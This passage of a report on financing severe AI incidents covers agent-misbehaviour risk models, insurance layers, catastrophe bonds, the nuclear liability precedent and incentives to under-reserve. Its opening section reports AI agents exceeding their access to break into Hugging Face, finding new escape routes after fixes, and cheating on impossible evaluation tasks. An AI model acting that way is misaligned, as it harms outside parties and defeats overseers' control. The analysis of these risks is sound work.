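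### Are AI agents a fault, an adversary or a third kind?

The sorting test classifies sources of loss by whether they respond to defences, which affects the method a planner should use. AI agents that exceed their authority fall into both categories.

There is a decent case for treating misbehaviour by AI agents as a random fault. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to complete test tasks and had no grievance against it or OpenAI. A developer can also run the same model on the same task thousands of times and count how often it oversteps its limits, which is impossible with a spy. Bouke cites studies that used tens of thousands of agent runs to estimate how likely a certain kind of misbehaviour was at each step.

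But unlike a faulty valve, an AI agent can look for another way out when one is closed. Within days of OpenAI repairing the service that its agents had misused, the agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* that such an escape results from the agent's pursuit of its score, not from random component failure, so methods designed for strategic opponents suit it. On this view, a planner who uses past escapes through a gap to estimate the saving from closing it will overstate that saving, because agents may find other gaps, much as thieves switch targets.

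The third view starts from the fact that the developer creates the agents' motive by training them, setting their tasks and deciding whether they may give up. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. He also cites a benchmark of impossible tasks in which the option to abort lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9%. A developer can therefore reduce its agents' motive to cheat by changing their tasks or letting them give up, whereas a company has no such control over burglars.

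Bouke's model shows how much this can matter. If an agent escapes with probability *e* on each attempt, and its run ends for any reason with probability *h*, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is

(*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*)

Take an impossible task with a 1% chance of escape per attempt and a limit of 50 attempts. If the agent never gives up, the chance of an escape is 39%. If it also has a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, this falls to 10%. (The percentages are invented, and real ones may change from one attempt to the next.)

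The third view fits the evidence best. It implies that the planner can use logs to estimate how often agents try to overstep, as for a fault, but should test the barriers as if against an attacker. It also means comparing spending on better training and solvable tasks with spending on barriers. The planner should not treat a thousand agents as independent risks, because copies of one model have the same habits, and in July they also shared their discoveries.

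### Do invented probabilities do more harm than good?

Many people distrust all of these numbers, with reason. A probability with no past cases behind it may be little more than a guess, but in a spreadsheet it looks like a measurement. Jackson and colleagues warn that more detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. The events these models describe have not occurred, so nobody can check the results against real cases.

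The usual reply is that any budget implies a probability. If the hypothetical developer sets aside $1 million a year to cover the expected loss from a $500 million incident, it is acting as if the yearly chance were 0.2%, while setting aside nothing would treat the chance as zero. Writing the probability down lets other people dispute it. Murray and colleagues defend publishing their uncertain estimates on similar grounds, because specific figures let experts see exactly where they disagree.

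That reply shows that a planner has to judge how likely the incident is, but not that a model with fifty uncertain inputs gives a better estimate than a sensible person's rough range. An organisation may also set a small budget because it has no more money, in which case we cannot infer a probability from the budget.

Planners can often avoid the dispute by asking a narrower question. Suppose that a safeguard costs $3 million a year and would halve the chance of the $500 million incident. It pays for itself if

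*p* × 0.5 × $500 million > $3 million,

that is, if the yearly chance *p* is above 1.2%. Nobody has to decide between 2% and 20%. Three of the five experts in the earlier example would approve the safeguard, and the planner can concentrate on why the other two would not. In the same spirit, Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree about the size of the damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. When a budget does need a figure, a range such as "0.5% to 5%, or $2.5 million to $25 million a year" is more honest than "1.7%", and it makes plain how much of the decision rests on judgment.

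## Dividing the loss into layers and paying for each

A developer with a good estimate of the yearly cost must still decide where $500 million would come from in the year of a severe incident. Governments that face hurricanes and earthquakes usually divide a possible loss into layers, each covering the range between two amounts, and arrange a different source of money for each layer. Insurers do much the same when they keep the first part of a large risk themselves and buy cover for the rest from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

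### The World Bank's three tiers

The World Bank, which advises disaster-prone countries on their finances, recommends three tiers of funding, described in its training material *Risk Layering Explained* (Financial Protection Forum, 2025). Budgetary instruments, such as reserve funds and contingency budgets, pay for small, frequent disasters. Contingent financing, such as a loan agreed beforehand, provides money immediately after a larger shock. Market-based instruments, such as insurance, cover the rarest and most severe events. The Bank's diagram for governments also includes international assistance, which the Financial Protection Forum labels "uncertain".

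The order of the tiers follows from their prices. Suppose that a planner wants $100 million of protection and can choose between three sources, with these invented prices:

- A reserve earns 4% a year less than the money would earn in the business.
- A credit line costs 0.5% a year in fees, and each dollar borrowed costs $1.20 to repay in today's money.
- Insurance costs twice the expected loss.

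The table gives the average yearly cost of each, including the loss itself:

| How often the loss occurs | Reserve | Credit line | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | $24.0 million | $24.5 million | $40.0 million |
| Once in 25 years | $8.0 million | $5.3 million | $8.0 million |
| Once in 50 years | $6.0 million | $2.9 million | $4.0 million |
| Once in 200 years | $4.5 million | $1.1 million | $1.0 million |

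A reserve is the cheapest way to cover frequent losses because the money gets used. For a rare loss, the money sits idle for decades, so insurance becomes cheaper. At these prices, insurance costs less than a reserve for losses that occur less than once every 25 years. The Financial Protection Forum similarly recommends insurance and similar products for events that occur less than once every 10 to 50 years, and calls them inefficient for more frequent ones.

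In *Evaluating Sovereign Disaster Risk Finance Strategies*, Clarke, Mahul and colleagues make this kind of comparison for a hypothetical small island state, looking for the mix of instruments with the lowest opportunity cost, which is what the money could have earned elsewhere. In *Cost Multiples for Pre-Arranged Financing*, the UK Government Actuary's Department and the Centre for Disaster Protection compare real contingent loans, grants, catastrophe bonds and regional insurance pools. They, too, find that the best-value instrument depends on how often the event happens.

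Timing matters as well as price, because "not all resources are needed at once" (Financial Protection Forum slides). In the earlier stress scenario, the invented developer had to find $230 million within months, while $270 million of legal claims came due two years later. It needs cash or credit for the early costs but could pay the claims from a slower source.

### The invented developer's four layers

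Suppose that the invented developer splits its $500 million incident at $5 million, $50 million and $300 million. Because the incident always costs $500 million, it always goes through all four layers, and the expected annual loss of each layer is 2% of its width. The heavy-tailed version, in which large incidents vary in cost, is more realistic. There, the expected annual loss of a layer between *a* and *b* is

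λ*u*^α × (*a*^(1−α) − *b*^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

as long as *a* is at or above the threshold *u*. As before, the developer has one incident above $10 million every six years (λ = 1/6), and the tail index α is 1.2. All figures are invented:

| Layer | Paid from | Expected annual loss, incident always costs $500 million | Heavy-tailed version: reached once in | Heavy-tailed version: expected annual loss |
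|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $5 million | Yearly budget | $0.1 million | 6 years | $0.8 million |
| $5 million to $50 million | Reserve | $0.9 million | 6 years | $3.1 million |
| $50 million to $300 million | Insurance | $5 million | 41 years | $1.8 million |
| $300 million to $500 million | Capital | $4 million | 355 years | $0.4 million |
| Above $500 million | No arrangement | $0 | 656 years | $3.8 million |

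Capital here means the owners' money that the company could lose and still keep operating. In the heavy-tailed version, incidents draw on the reserve every few years and reach the insured layer about once in 41 years, similar to the frequencies assumed for the World Bank's tiers. But 38% of the expected cost lies above $500 million, where the developer has arranged no way to cover it.

If an insurer charges twice the expected loss to cover the third layer in the original example, the premium is $10 million a year for $250 million of cover. The developer's average yearly cost rises from $12 million to $17 million, not counting the cost of holding the reserve. In return, a severe year costs it $262 million instead of $502 million. Whether that is worth an extra $5 million a year depends on whether the developer could survive the larger loss.

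Every layer in the original example has a 2% chance of being needed, so at the earlier prices, insuring the second layer would cost $1.8 million a year, less than the $2.7 million for a $45 million reserve. The developer should probably keep the reserve anyway, because it has to pay investigators in the first week and an insurer may take months to accept a claim. Insurers also want customers to bear the first part of any loss, so that customers still have a reason to prevent it.

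### What catastrophe cover costs

Twice the expected loss is a relatively low price for catastrophe cover. Investors in catastrophe bonds, which work much like insurance, have usually received between two and five times the expected loss. The multiple falls when many investors want the bonds and rises after years of heavy losses. At five times the expected loss, the developer's premium would be $25 million a year.

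The multiple also tends to be higher for rarer losses, because the insurer's investors want a return every year on the capital held for the claim. Suppose that this costs a share *c* of the promised amount each year, and that the claim has a yearly chance *p*. Ignoring the insurer's running costs, the premium as a multiple of the expected loss is

multiple = (*p* + *c*) / *p* = 1 + *c*/*p*

If *c* is 2%, the multiple is 2 for a loss with a 2% yearly chance, 5 for one with a 0.5% chance and 11 for one with a 0.2% chance. The higher multiple for rarer losses is one reason companies often leave their highest layers uninsured, even though a loss there would hurt them most.

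An insurer can lower *c* by combining unrelated risks, because a Japanese earthquake and a Florida hurricane are unlikely to draw on the same capital in the same year. AI losses are harder to combine. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

Disagreement about the probability raises the price further. If the developer puts the yearly chance at 2% and the insurer puts it at 4%, a premium of twice the insurer's expected loss is four times the developer's own estimate of the expected loss. AI catastrophe cover has no established multiple because buyers and sellers have not agreed on the expected loss needed to calculate one.

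### How each instrument pays, and when it does not

A reserve is the fastest source of money. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Disaster Risk Finance Instruments*, governments agree on the rules for spending it in advance so that they can respond quickly. A company's reserve fails if managers spend it on something else in quiet years, or if a second incident comes before they refill it. Managers are less likely to divert the money if it is in a separate account that only the board can release.

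A captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, is a more formal kind of reserve. The firm pays it premiums, and the captive holds the money under insurance rules and can buy cover from reinsurers that do not sell directly to ordinary companies. But the captive's own funds still have to come from the developer. Premiums equal to the expected loss would build them up as slowly as saving in quiet years, so the developer would have to put in most of the money at the start. A captive may also be unable to pay if it has lent its assets back to a parent that is now in financial trouble.

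With a credit line, the developer pays a fee for the right to borrow later. *IBRD Financial Products* describes a credit line that the World Bank offers governments, which typically makes money available immediately after a natural or health disaster. Commercial lenders often include a clause that lets them refuse if the borrower's business has deteriorated badly, and a severe AI incident might well count. Even if the lender pays, the developer has only postponed the loss. GFDRR, a disaster-risk fund that the World Bank manages, therefore groups credit lines with reserves as ways of keeping a risk, and classes insurance and catastrophe bonds as ways of passing it on.

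Liability insurance pays claims by other people, and usually the cost of defending against them, up to a limit. It does not replace the developer's own lost revenue, which needs separate cover. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an insurer that declines to renew after an incident may not have to pay claims that arrive later. Disputes with insurers can also take years. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion to a cyberattack in 2017. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which Merck's policies excluded, and the company did not reach a final settlement until 2024.

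A catastrophe bond avoids some of these delays, because investors hand over the money before anything happens:

1. Investors pay $250 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them, say, $10 million a year, on top of the interest from those assets.
3. If a defined event occurs before the bond ends, the developer receives some or all of the $250 million.
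4. If no such event occurs, investors get their money back.

By October 2024, the World Bank had helped its clients transfer $6.5 billion of disaster risk, including $4.7 billion through bonds covering hurricanes, earthquakes and pandemics, according to its *Disaster Risk Transfer* (2024).

Many of these bonds pay according to a measurement, such as a storm's air pressure, rather than the damage. This makes payment quick, but the measurement may not match the loss. Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica in July 2024 but did not meet the conditions of the country's $150 million bond, so the bond paid nothing. In October 2025, the stronger Hurricane Melissa met them, and the bond paid in full.

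In *Parametric insurance for extreme risks*, Lopez and Thomas (2023) show that this mismatch is worst for heavy-tailed losses. If the losses have a heavier tail than the payments, the average shortfall grows at least in proportion to the size of the loss. Choosing a measurement more closely correlated with the loss reduces this growth when losses follow a bell curve. It also helps somewhat when losses are heavy-tailed, but the shortfall still grows proportionally. One of their examples is data breach insurance that pays according to the number of stolen records. An AI developer could easily lose $500 million from a breach with few stolen records, so it would need another source of money to cover the difference between the payment and the loss.

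In an industry pool, companies agree to share one another's losses, either by paying premiums in advance or by contributing after an incident. A pool fails when one cause hits many members at once, or when the members who must pay have no money. AI developers use similar methods and sell to many of the same customers, so an incident at one could reduce the income of all of them.

A state backstop covers losses too large for private insurers to manage. After insurers stopped covering terrorism following the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress created a programme that reimburses them for most of their terrorism losses above a certain amount. Such a programme covers only the amounts and kinds of event specified in the law. Without such a law, a government may still help, but a company that relies on this has no guaranteed funding for these losses.

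### The market for AI cover

A developer that wants to insure a $250 million layer today would struggle to find enough cover. In October 2025, Dey summarised for Reuters a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, but everyone it spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. Reuters could not confirm the report.

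Policies written specifically for AI are much smaller. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The invented developer would need to stack five to ten of them to fill its third layer. Each could have different wording, and a dispute over one might delay payment from those above it.

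#### Exclusions and narrow definitions

Ordinary business policies often still cover AI losses because they do not mention AI, but insurers are now adding exclusions. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

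These numbers count permissions, and insurers may not use all of them. Bloomberg Law says that insurers have made limited use of AI exclusions so far and that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions for cyberattacks, data or professional services. CSIS expects that AI exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals. A developer can address both concerns by checking its policies before they renew to see which exclusions an insurer could apply to its worst scenario.

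Small differences in wording may decide whether an insurer pays a claim. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output can apply to losses only slightly connected to AI, while one limited to claims "for" a particular loss is narrower. Dedicated AI policies have gaps too. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The first restriction would probably exclude an unreleased research model, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the second could exclude almost any large language model.

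#### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

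Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over risks they leave out. CBS News quotes an expert on share offerings saying that long lists are common. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence about how much cover insurers could offer, but it is consistent with what Kalinich said a year earlier. CSIS also cites an industry assessment that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss, how often losses occur, and how much the insurer can find out about the customer.

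#### Proposals for catastrophe cover

Trout and colleagues think that companies using AI agents could get cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. They expect the worst losses, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, to need separate arrangements. Their suggestions include a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most capable models, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. They warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then suddenly withdrew cover.

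A mutual could start soonest, because it needs only agreement and money from the developers. It would let each developer's engineers inspect the others' safeguards, which an outside insurer may not understand. But with only a few members, it would spread losses poorly. Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside money, though someone would first have to define an AI catastrophe precisely enough for investors to price the risk.

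CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because nobody can price the layers without knowing how often losses occur. That order makes sense for ordinary AI losses. But even a complete database would contain no cases of an unprecedented catastrophe, so the government would have to use judgment to set the terms for covering one.

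### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear plants in 1957. Private insurers would provide only about $60 million per plant, and electricity companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million.

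Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. For large commercial reactors, the arrangement now works like this:

1. The operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, this adds almost $16 billion.
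3. Above that amount, the operators owe nothing more. The law commits Congress to consider further compensation but promises no particular sum.

Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, so no money sits idle. The arrangement also gives each owner a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance.

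Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer, and no accident has drawn on the second. A much worse accident would exhaust both. Compensation after the Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American arrangement could provide. Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy because operators do not pay for cover against the largest accidents. Supporters answer that victims of an uninsured operator might get far less, since a bankrupt company cannot pay unlimited damages.

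The pool would be harder to copy for AI. If six developers had to raise the same $16 billion, each would owe more than $2.6 billion, compared with about $166 million for each reactor. The largest could pay this, but a smaller one might go bankrupt and leave its share to the others. An AI law would also have to define what counts as an accident. Investigators can measure the location and source of a radiation release, but a cyberattack that used several companies' models might have no single responsible developer.

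Compulsory insurance for the first layer and contributions after the event for the next transfer best to AI, because both work without an accurate estimate of how often accidents happen. The cap on liability is harder to justify. In 1957 it helped persuade companies to enter an industry that hardly existed, but AI developers are already raising large sums without one.

### When a developer can carry the loss itself

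A company that cannot buy enough insurance may have to pay for losses with its own money. Dey reports that OpenAI considered setting aside investors' funds and discussed creating a captive insurer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts those funds at roughly $60 billion.

Anthropic, for example, held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to figures from its prospectus quoted by thezvi. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. An incident costing $500 million would use 0.4% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain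 Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026).

A company this rich gains almost nothing by insuring a moderate loss. Economists often describe caution with a model in which every halving of wealth does equal harm. A company with wealth *W* that faces a loss *L* with yearly probability *p* should then pay a premium of at most

*W* × (1 − (1 − *L*/*W*)^*p*)

For the invented developer's $250 million layer and 2% probability, leaving the other layers aside, this gives:

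| Wealth | Highest premium worth paying | Multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $10.6 million | 2.1 |
| $600 million | $6.4 million | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | $5.7 million | 1.1 |
| $131.7 billion | $5.0 million | 1.0 |

If the premium is $10 million, only the company with $300 million should buy the insurance. The company with Anthropic's holdings should refuse any premium noticeably above the expected loss, unless the insurer also provides something valuable, such as inspections or help with claims.

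However, by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had already committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Muppidi and Hirsch note that some of these contracts can be cancelled, but others require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. They also report that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. An incident that drove those customers away would reduce Anthropic's income but leave most of its bills unchanged.

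A severe incident would probably also cost Anthropic more than it would cost the invented developer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day, so closing all its products for 60 days would cost it about $11 billion in sales, before any investigation or lawsuit. The cash it held in June would cover that about ten times over, but the company may also need it for computing contracts. Lenders also see some risk, with Anthropic's bonds rated BB+, just below investment grade, according to thezvi.

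Anthropic has since raised more money. It expected about $79.4 billion from its November 2026 share offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports plans for another $26 billion through private share sales. The new money strengthens the case for Anthropic to carry moderate losses itself, provided it does not commit that money to computing as well.

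On these figures, Anthropic can reasonably pay for losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a few billion, without insurance. A separate reserve would still be wise, since cash the company is free to spend on computing may be gone when an incident happens. The argument does not extend to a loss of $100 billion or more, which could use up most of the company's money and leave victims to bear whatever it could not pay.

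Smaller developers are in a worse position. A company with $300 million would benefit most from the insured layer, but current AI insurance policies would cover only a fraction of that layer. The company can look for credit that would remain available after an incident, join a pool if one exists, or reduce its largest possible loss, for example by holding less customer data and giving its agents less access to other companies' systems.

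## Why organisations set aside too little even when they know the risk

Some organisations hold little money against a severe loss because they cannot get more. Others could set aside more but do not, even when their own analysts have estimated the risk reasonably well. Accounting rules, the incentives of owners and managers, the way people learn from experience, and the way voters treat politicians all discourage them from doing so. There is also a respectable argument that holding little is often correct.

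### Why company accounts leave out future disasters

A company cannot record a provision for an accident that has not happened. Deloitte explains that under US rules, it can record even a loss from a past event only if the loss is probable and can be reasonably estimated. *Sales and use taxes* notes that the US glossary defines "probable" as likely to occur and gives no percentage. The international standard defines it as more likely than not.

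These tests make a loss appear in the accounts all at once. Suppose the invented developer faces a lawsuit over a past incident and would have to pay $100 million if it lost. Under the international rules, it records nothing if its chance of losing is 40%, and usually the full $100 million if the chance is 60%, even though the expected cost rises only from $40 million to $60 million.

Even insurers, whose business includes covering catastrophes, work under a similar restriction. An insurer can allow for hurricanes that might strike during policies it has already sold, but it cannot keep part of this year's premiums as a provision for hurricanes under policies it will sell in later years. After a quiet season, it has to report the unspent premiums as profit.

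Accounting bodies had a good reason for this. Suppose a company earns $80 million in one year and $20 million in the next. If it could provide $30 million for "future catastrophes" in the good year and cancel the provision in the bad one, it would report $50 million both times. Investors would not notice that the business had weakened, and an auditor could hardly prove the provision false, since nobody knows the true probability. Wood and co-authors raise the possibility that insurers' managers also manipulate earnings by exploiting the uncertainty after a disaster, but add that managers may instead work harder to keep investors informed.

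The drawback is that quiet years look better than they are. If the hypothetical developer earns $60 million before the cost of any severe incident, it reports $60 million in 98% of years, the same as a competitor that faces no such risk. If it could charge the expected $10 million a year, it would report $50 million. Tax also makes it harder to set money aside, because US law generally doesn't let a company deduct money it has only saved. At a 21% tax rate, the developer has to earn about $12.7 million before tax to save $10 million.

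Accounting rules still let a company hold as much cash as it likes, and its board can earmark part of the owners' equity for disasters as long as this does not reduce reported profit. US rules also require a note in the accounts about losses from past events when those losses are reasonably possible but not probable. Insurance premiums count as an ordinary expense, but premiums paid to a captive (an insurer the company owns) cancel out when the company combines its accounts with the captive's.

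Regulators can require a reserve. US states make mortgage insurers set aside half of their premiums for ten years in the accounts they file with regulators, regardless of what they report to investors. Several of these insurers still failed after the housing crash of 2008, when claims exceeded their reserves.

A developer's internal accounts don't have to follow these rules, so the developer can use them to correct the distortion. It can charge each product team its share of the expected $10 million every year and judge the team on what remains.

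### Owners who cannot lose more than the company

If a company causes more harm than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and some of its victims go without compensation. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains that its owners have less at stake than the law assumes, so they have too little reason to take care.

Suppose that the invented developer's severe incident would do $2 billion of harm to other people, and that the developer has only $400 million in assets. The yearly chance is still 2%. A safeguard costing $12 million a year would halve it. The table compares the victims' position with the owners' (all figures are invented):

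| Whose loss | Loss in a severe incident | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, before any compensation | $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| Owners, counting only the company's assets | $400 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Owners, also counting $3 billion of future profits | $3.4 billion | $68 million | $34 million |

The safeguard would spare the victims $20 million a year, but owners who think only of their assets would pay at most $4 million for it. They would have even less reason to fund a reserve. If they put another $100 million into the company, the victims would receive it after a severe incident and the company would still fail. The extra money would raise the owners' expected loss by $2 million a year without benefiting them, so they would do better to take it as dividends.

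This reasoning can be too simple because bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits, as the last row of the table shows. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident may take more care than the harm justifies, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor sales takes too little. If the safeguard delayed the invented developer's products and so raised its chance of commercial failure by one percentage point, the owners would lose an expected $34 million a year (1% of $3.4 billion). That would cancel their entire gain from the safeguard, even before counting the cost of the safeguard itself.

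(Limited assets can also make safety slightly cheaper, because a bankrupt company has in effect paid for it with money its victims would have received. At a 2% chance of bankruptcy, this takes only about $0.2 million off the $12 million.)

Trout reports strong evidence from environmental damage that companies with few assets take less care. Households appear to respond similarly. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* compares US housing markets during the boom and bust and finds that flood insurance purchases rose and fell with home equity, the part of a home's value that belongs to the owner rather than the lender. An owner with $10,000 of equity in a $300,000 house may lose only that $10,000 by abandoning it after a flood, so the mortgage already works as a kind of insurance.

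The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. If the invented developer had to insure the full $2 billion and the premium equalled the expected loss, the safeguard would cut the premium from $40 million to $20 million, so the developer would have a financial reason to spend $12 million on it. This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is in place. Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling, which Trout cites, found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

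A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Evans and Gilpatric prefer this, because financial distress is what distorts the company's choices. Trout objects that if a company must close whenever its assets fall below a minimum, raising that minimum pushes more companies towards closure.

### Rescue by the state and managers who leave early

Owners have less to fear if they expect the government to rescue them. Governments cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse, and the bank rescues of 2008 are the standard example. If the hypothetical developer's owners put the chance of a full rescue at 50%, their expected loss in the last row of the table falls from $68 million to $34 million, and the safeguard's value to them falls to $17 million.

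Government help can also take less obvious forms, such as emergency services, payments to victims or favourable contracts. Trout thinks the leading AI companies increasingly meet the conditions for a rescue, because politicians of both main US parties treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security. But a disaster could turn the public against the industry, and a government under pressure to punish a company is less likely to rescue it. Trout found little sign that the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill received lasting public subsidy, although they relied on the government's emergency response. A government can reduce the problem by charging for its guarantee beforehand, but it often sets the price badly. The US terrorism insurance programme, for example, charges insurers only after an attack, and at a flat rate.

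Managers have shorter horizons than owners. A chief executive who stays for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before the invented developer has a severe incident. If the chief executive receives 2% of profits as a bonus, the $12 million safeguard would reduce that bonus by $240,000 a year, or $1.2 million over the five years. It would also lower the chance of an incident in that time from 9.6% to 4.9%. The safeguard is worthwhile for the chief executive only if an incident would cost them personally more than about $25 million.

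Trout cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. Trout also quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on how hard it is to hold people accountable for preventing very rare accidents when they stay in their jobs for only a few years.

Boards often try to get managers to think further ahead by holding back part of their pay. Even if the invented developer could reclaim bonuses for ten years after the manager left, there would be only a 26% chance of a severe incident in the full fifteen years. An internal charge works better because it applies whether or not an incident happens. If the board deducted the expected harm of $40 million from the profit used to calculate bonuses, the safeguard would add $8 million to that profit every year. The manager would have a reason to argue that the probability is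 lower than 2%, so someone else should set that figure.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Trout asked which of these problems affect the developers of the most capable AI models. To test whether they are judgment-proof, he assumed a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Many start-ups could not, including Mistral and Cohere, whose yearly revenues were then about $30 million and $100 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster.

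Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concluded that limited assets were not the industry's main problem. This contradicted his earlier work, which counts in its favour. His figures for AI companies date from mid-2025, and Anthropic's finances since then support his conclusion. A $20 billion liability would have taken about 15% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026, though the company has promised far larger sums to its computing suppliers. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and a catastrophe could cost much more. At $200 billion, Anthropic would be judgment-proof too, unless it could raise the difference.

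Trout considers other distortions more important:

- Companies race for customers, and a safeguard against a very rare catastrophe wins few of them. A more reliable chatbot wins many.
- Competitors can copy safety research, so the company that pays for it receives only part of the benefit.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of all, but the careless company would bear only part of that damage.
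- Founders of start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic, and the company that builds a risky system first is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk.

The last of these would affect a budget even if the average developer judged the risk correctly. In the earlier example, five experts put the yearly chance of a $500 million incident at between 0.1% and 20%. If each ran a competing company, the one who estimated 0.1% would budget $0.5 million a year and move ahead fastest.

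As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of companies rushing their safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Both concern prevention, so they are weak evidence of how much money developers hold for the aftermath. OpenAI's pause in training in the summer of 2026 shows that a developer will give up some progress for safety, but it came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

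Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its parent, because the parent would still carry its own risk. His plan would need far more cover than insurers now sell to AI developers.

### Why experience teaches too little, then too much

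People also misjudge rare losses when they have no incentive to. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had some students learn about gambles by clicking buttons to sample the outcomes, while others read the same gambles as written probabilities. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Taking the certain loss is like buying insurance for slightly less than the expected loss of 3.2 points. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

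Some of the second group had never seen the large loss, and those who had seen it gave more weight to their latest draws. The readers' choices were also an imperfect standard, because people often overweight small probabilities that they see written down. A manager who reads "2% a year, $500 million" may budget more than one who has worked through ten quiet years, and a vivid scenario might lead the first manager to budget too much.

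Flood insurance shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood-insurance policies across the United States. Purchases are a fair measure of what people believe about the risk because the government programme always offers cover and hardly changes its price after a flood (American Economic Association, 2016). The data cover 10,841 communities and the floods from 1990 to 2007 that led to a presidential disaster declaration (LSE, 2014). Purchases jumped in the year after a flood and then declined, and the effect had gone nine years after the flood.

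Towns that had not flooded but received the same television stations as the flooded towns also bought more insurance, at a third of the flooded towns' rate. People evidently learn from others' disasters, though less than from their own.

Gallagher found that the pattern best fits a model in which people update their beliefs sensibly but forget older floods or never fully learned about them. In a simple version of this model, managers at the invented developer estimate the risk from past years, giving each year 80% as much weight as the one after it (the 80% is invented). Straight after their first severe incident, they put the yearly chance of another at 20%. After nine quiet years they put it at 2.7%, close to the true 2%, and after twenty at 0.2%. The estimate starts ten times too high and ends almost ten times too low, although the risk never changes.

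Some of the decline in flood insurance could be due to residents moving away, since newcomers may not know about the last flood. Companies lose staff too, so they need a written record of past losses, which helps most if budget rules require planners to use all of it. It also helps to make long commitments while people still remember the last incident. For example, a company could sign a five-year insurance policy or credit agreement in the year after a severe incident, when its board will most readily approve one, though the price may be high then.

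### What voters reward

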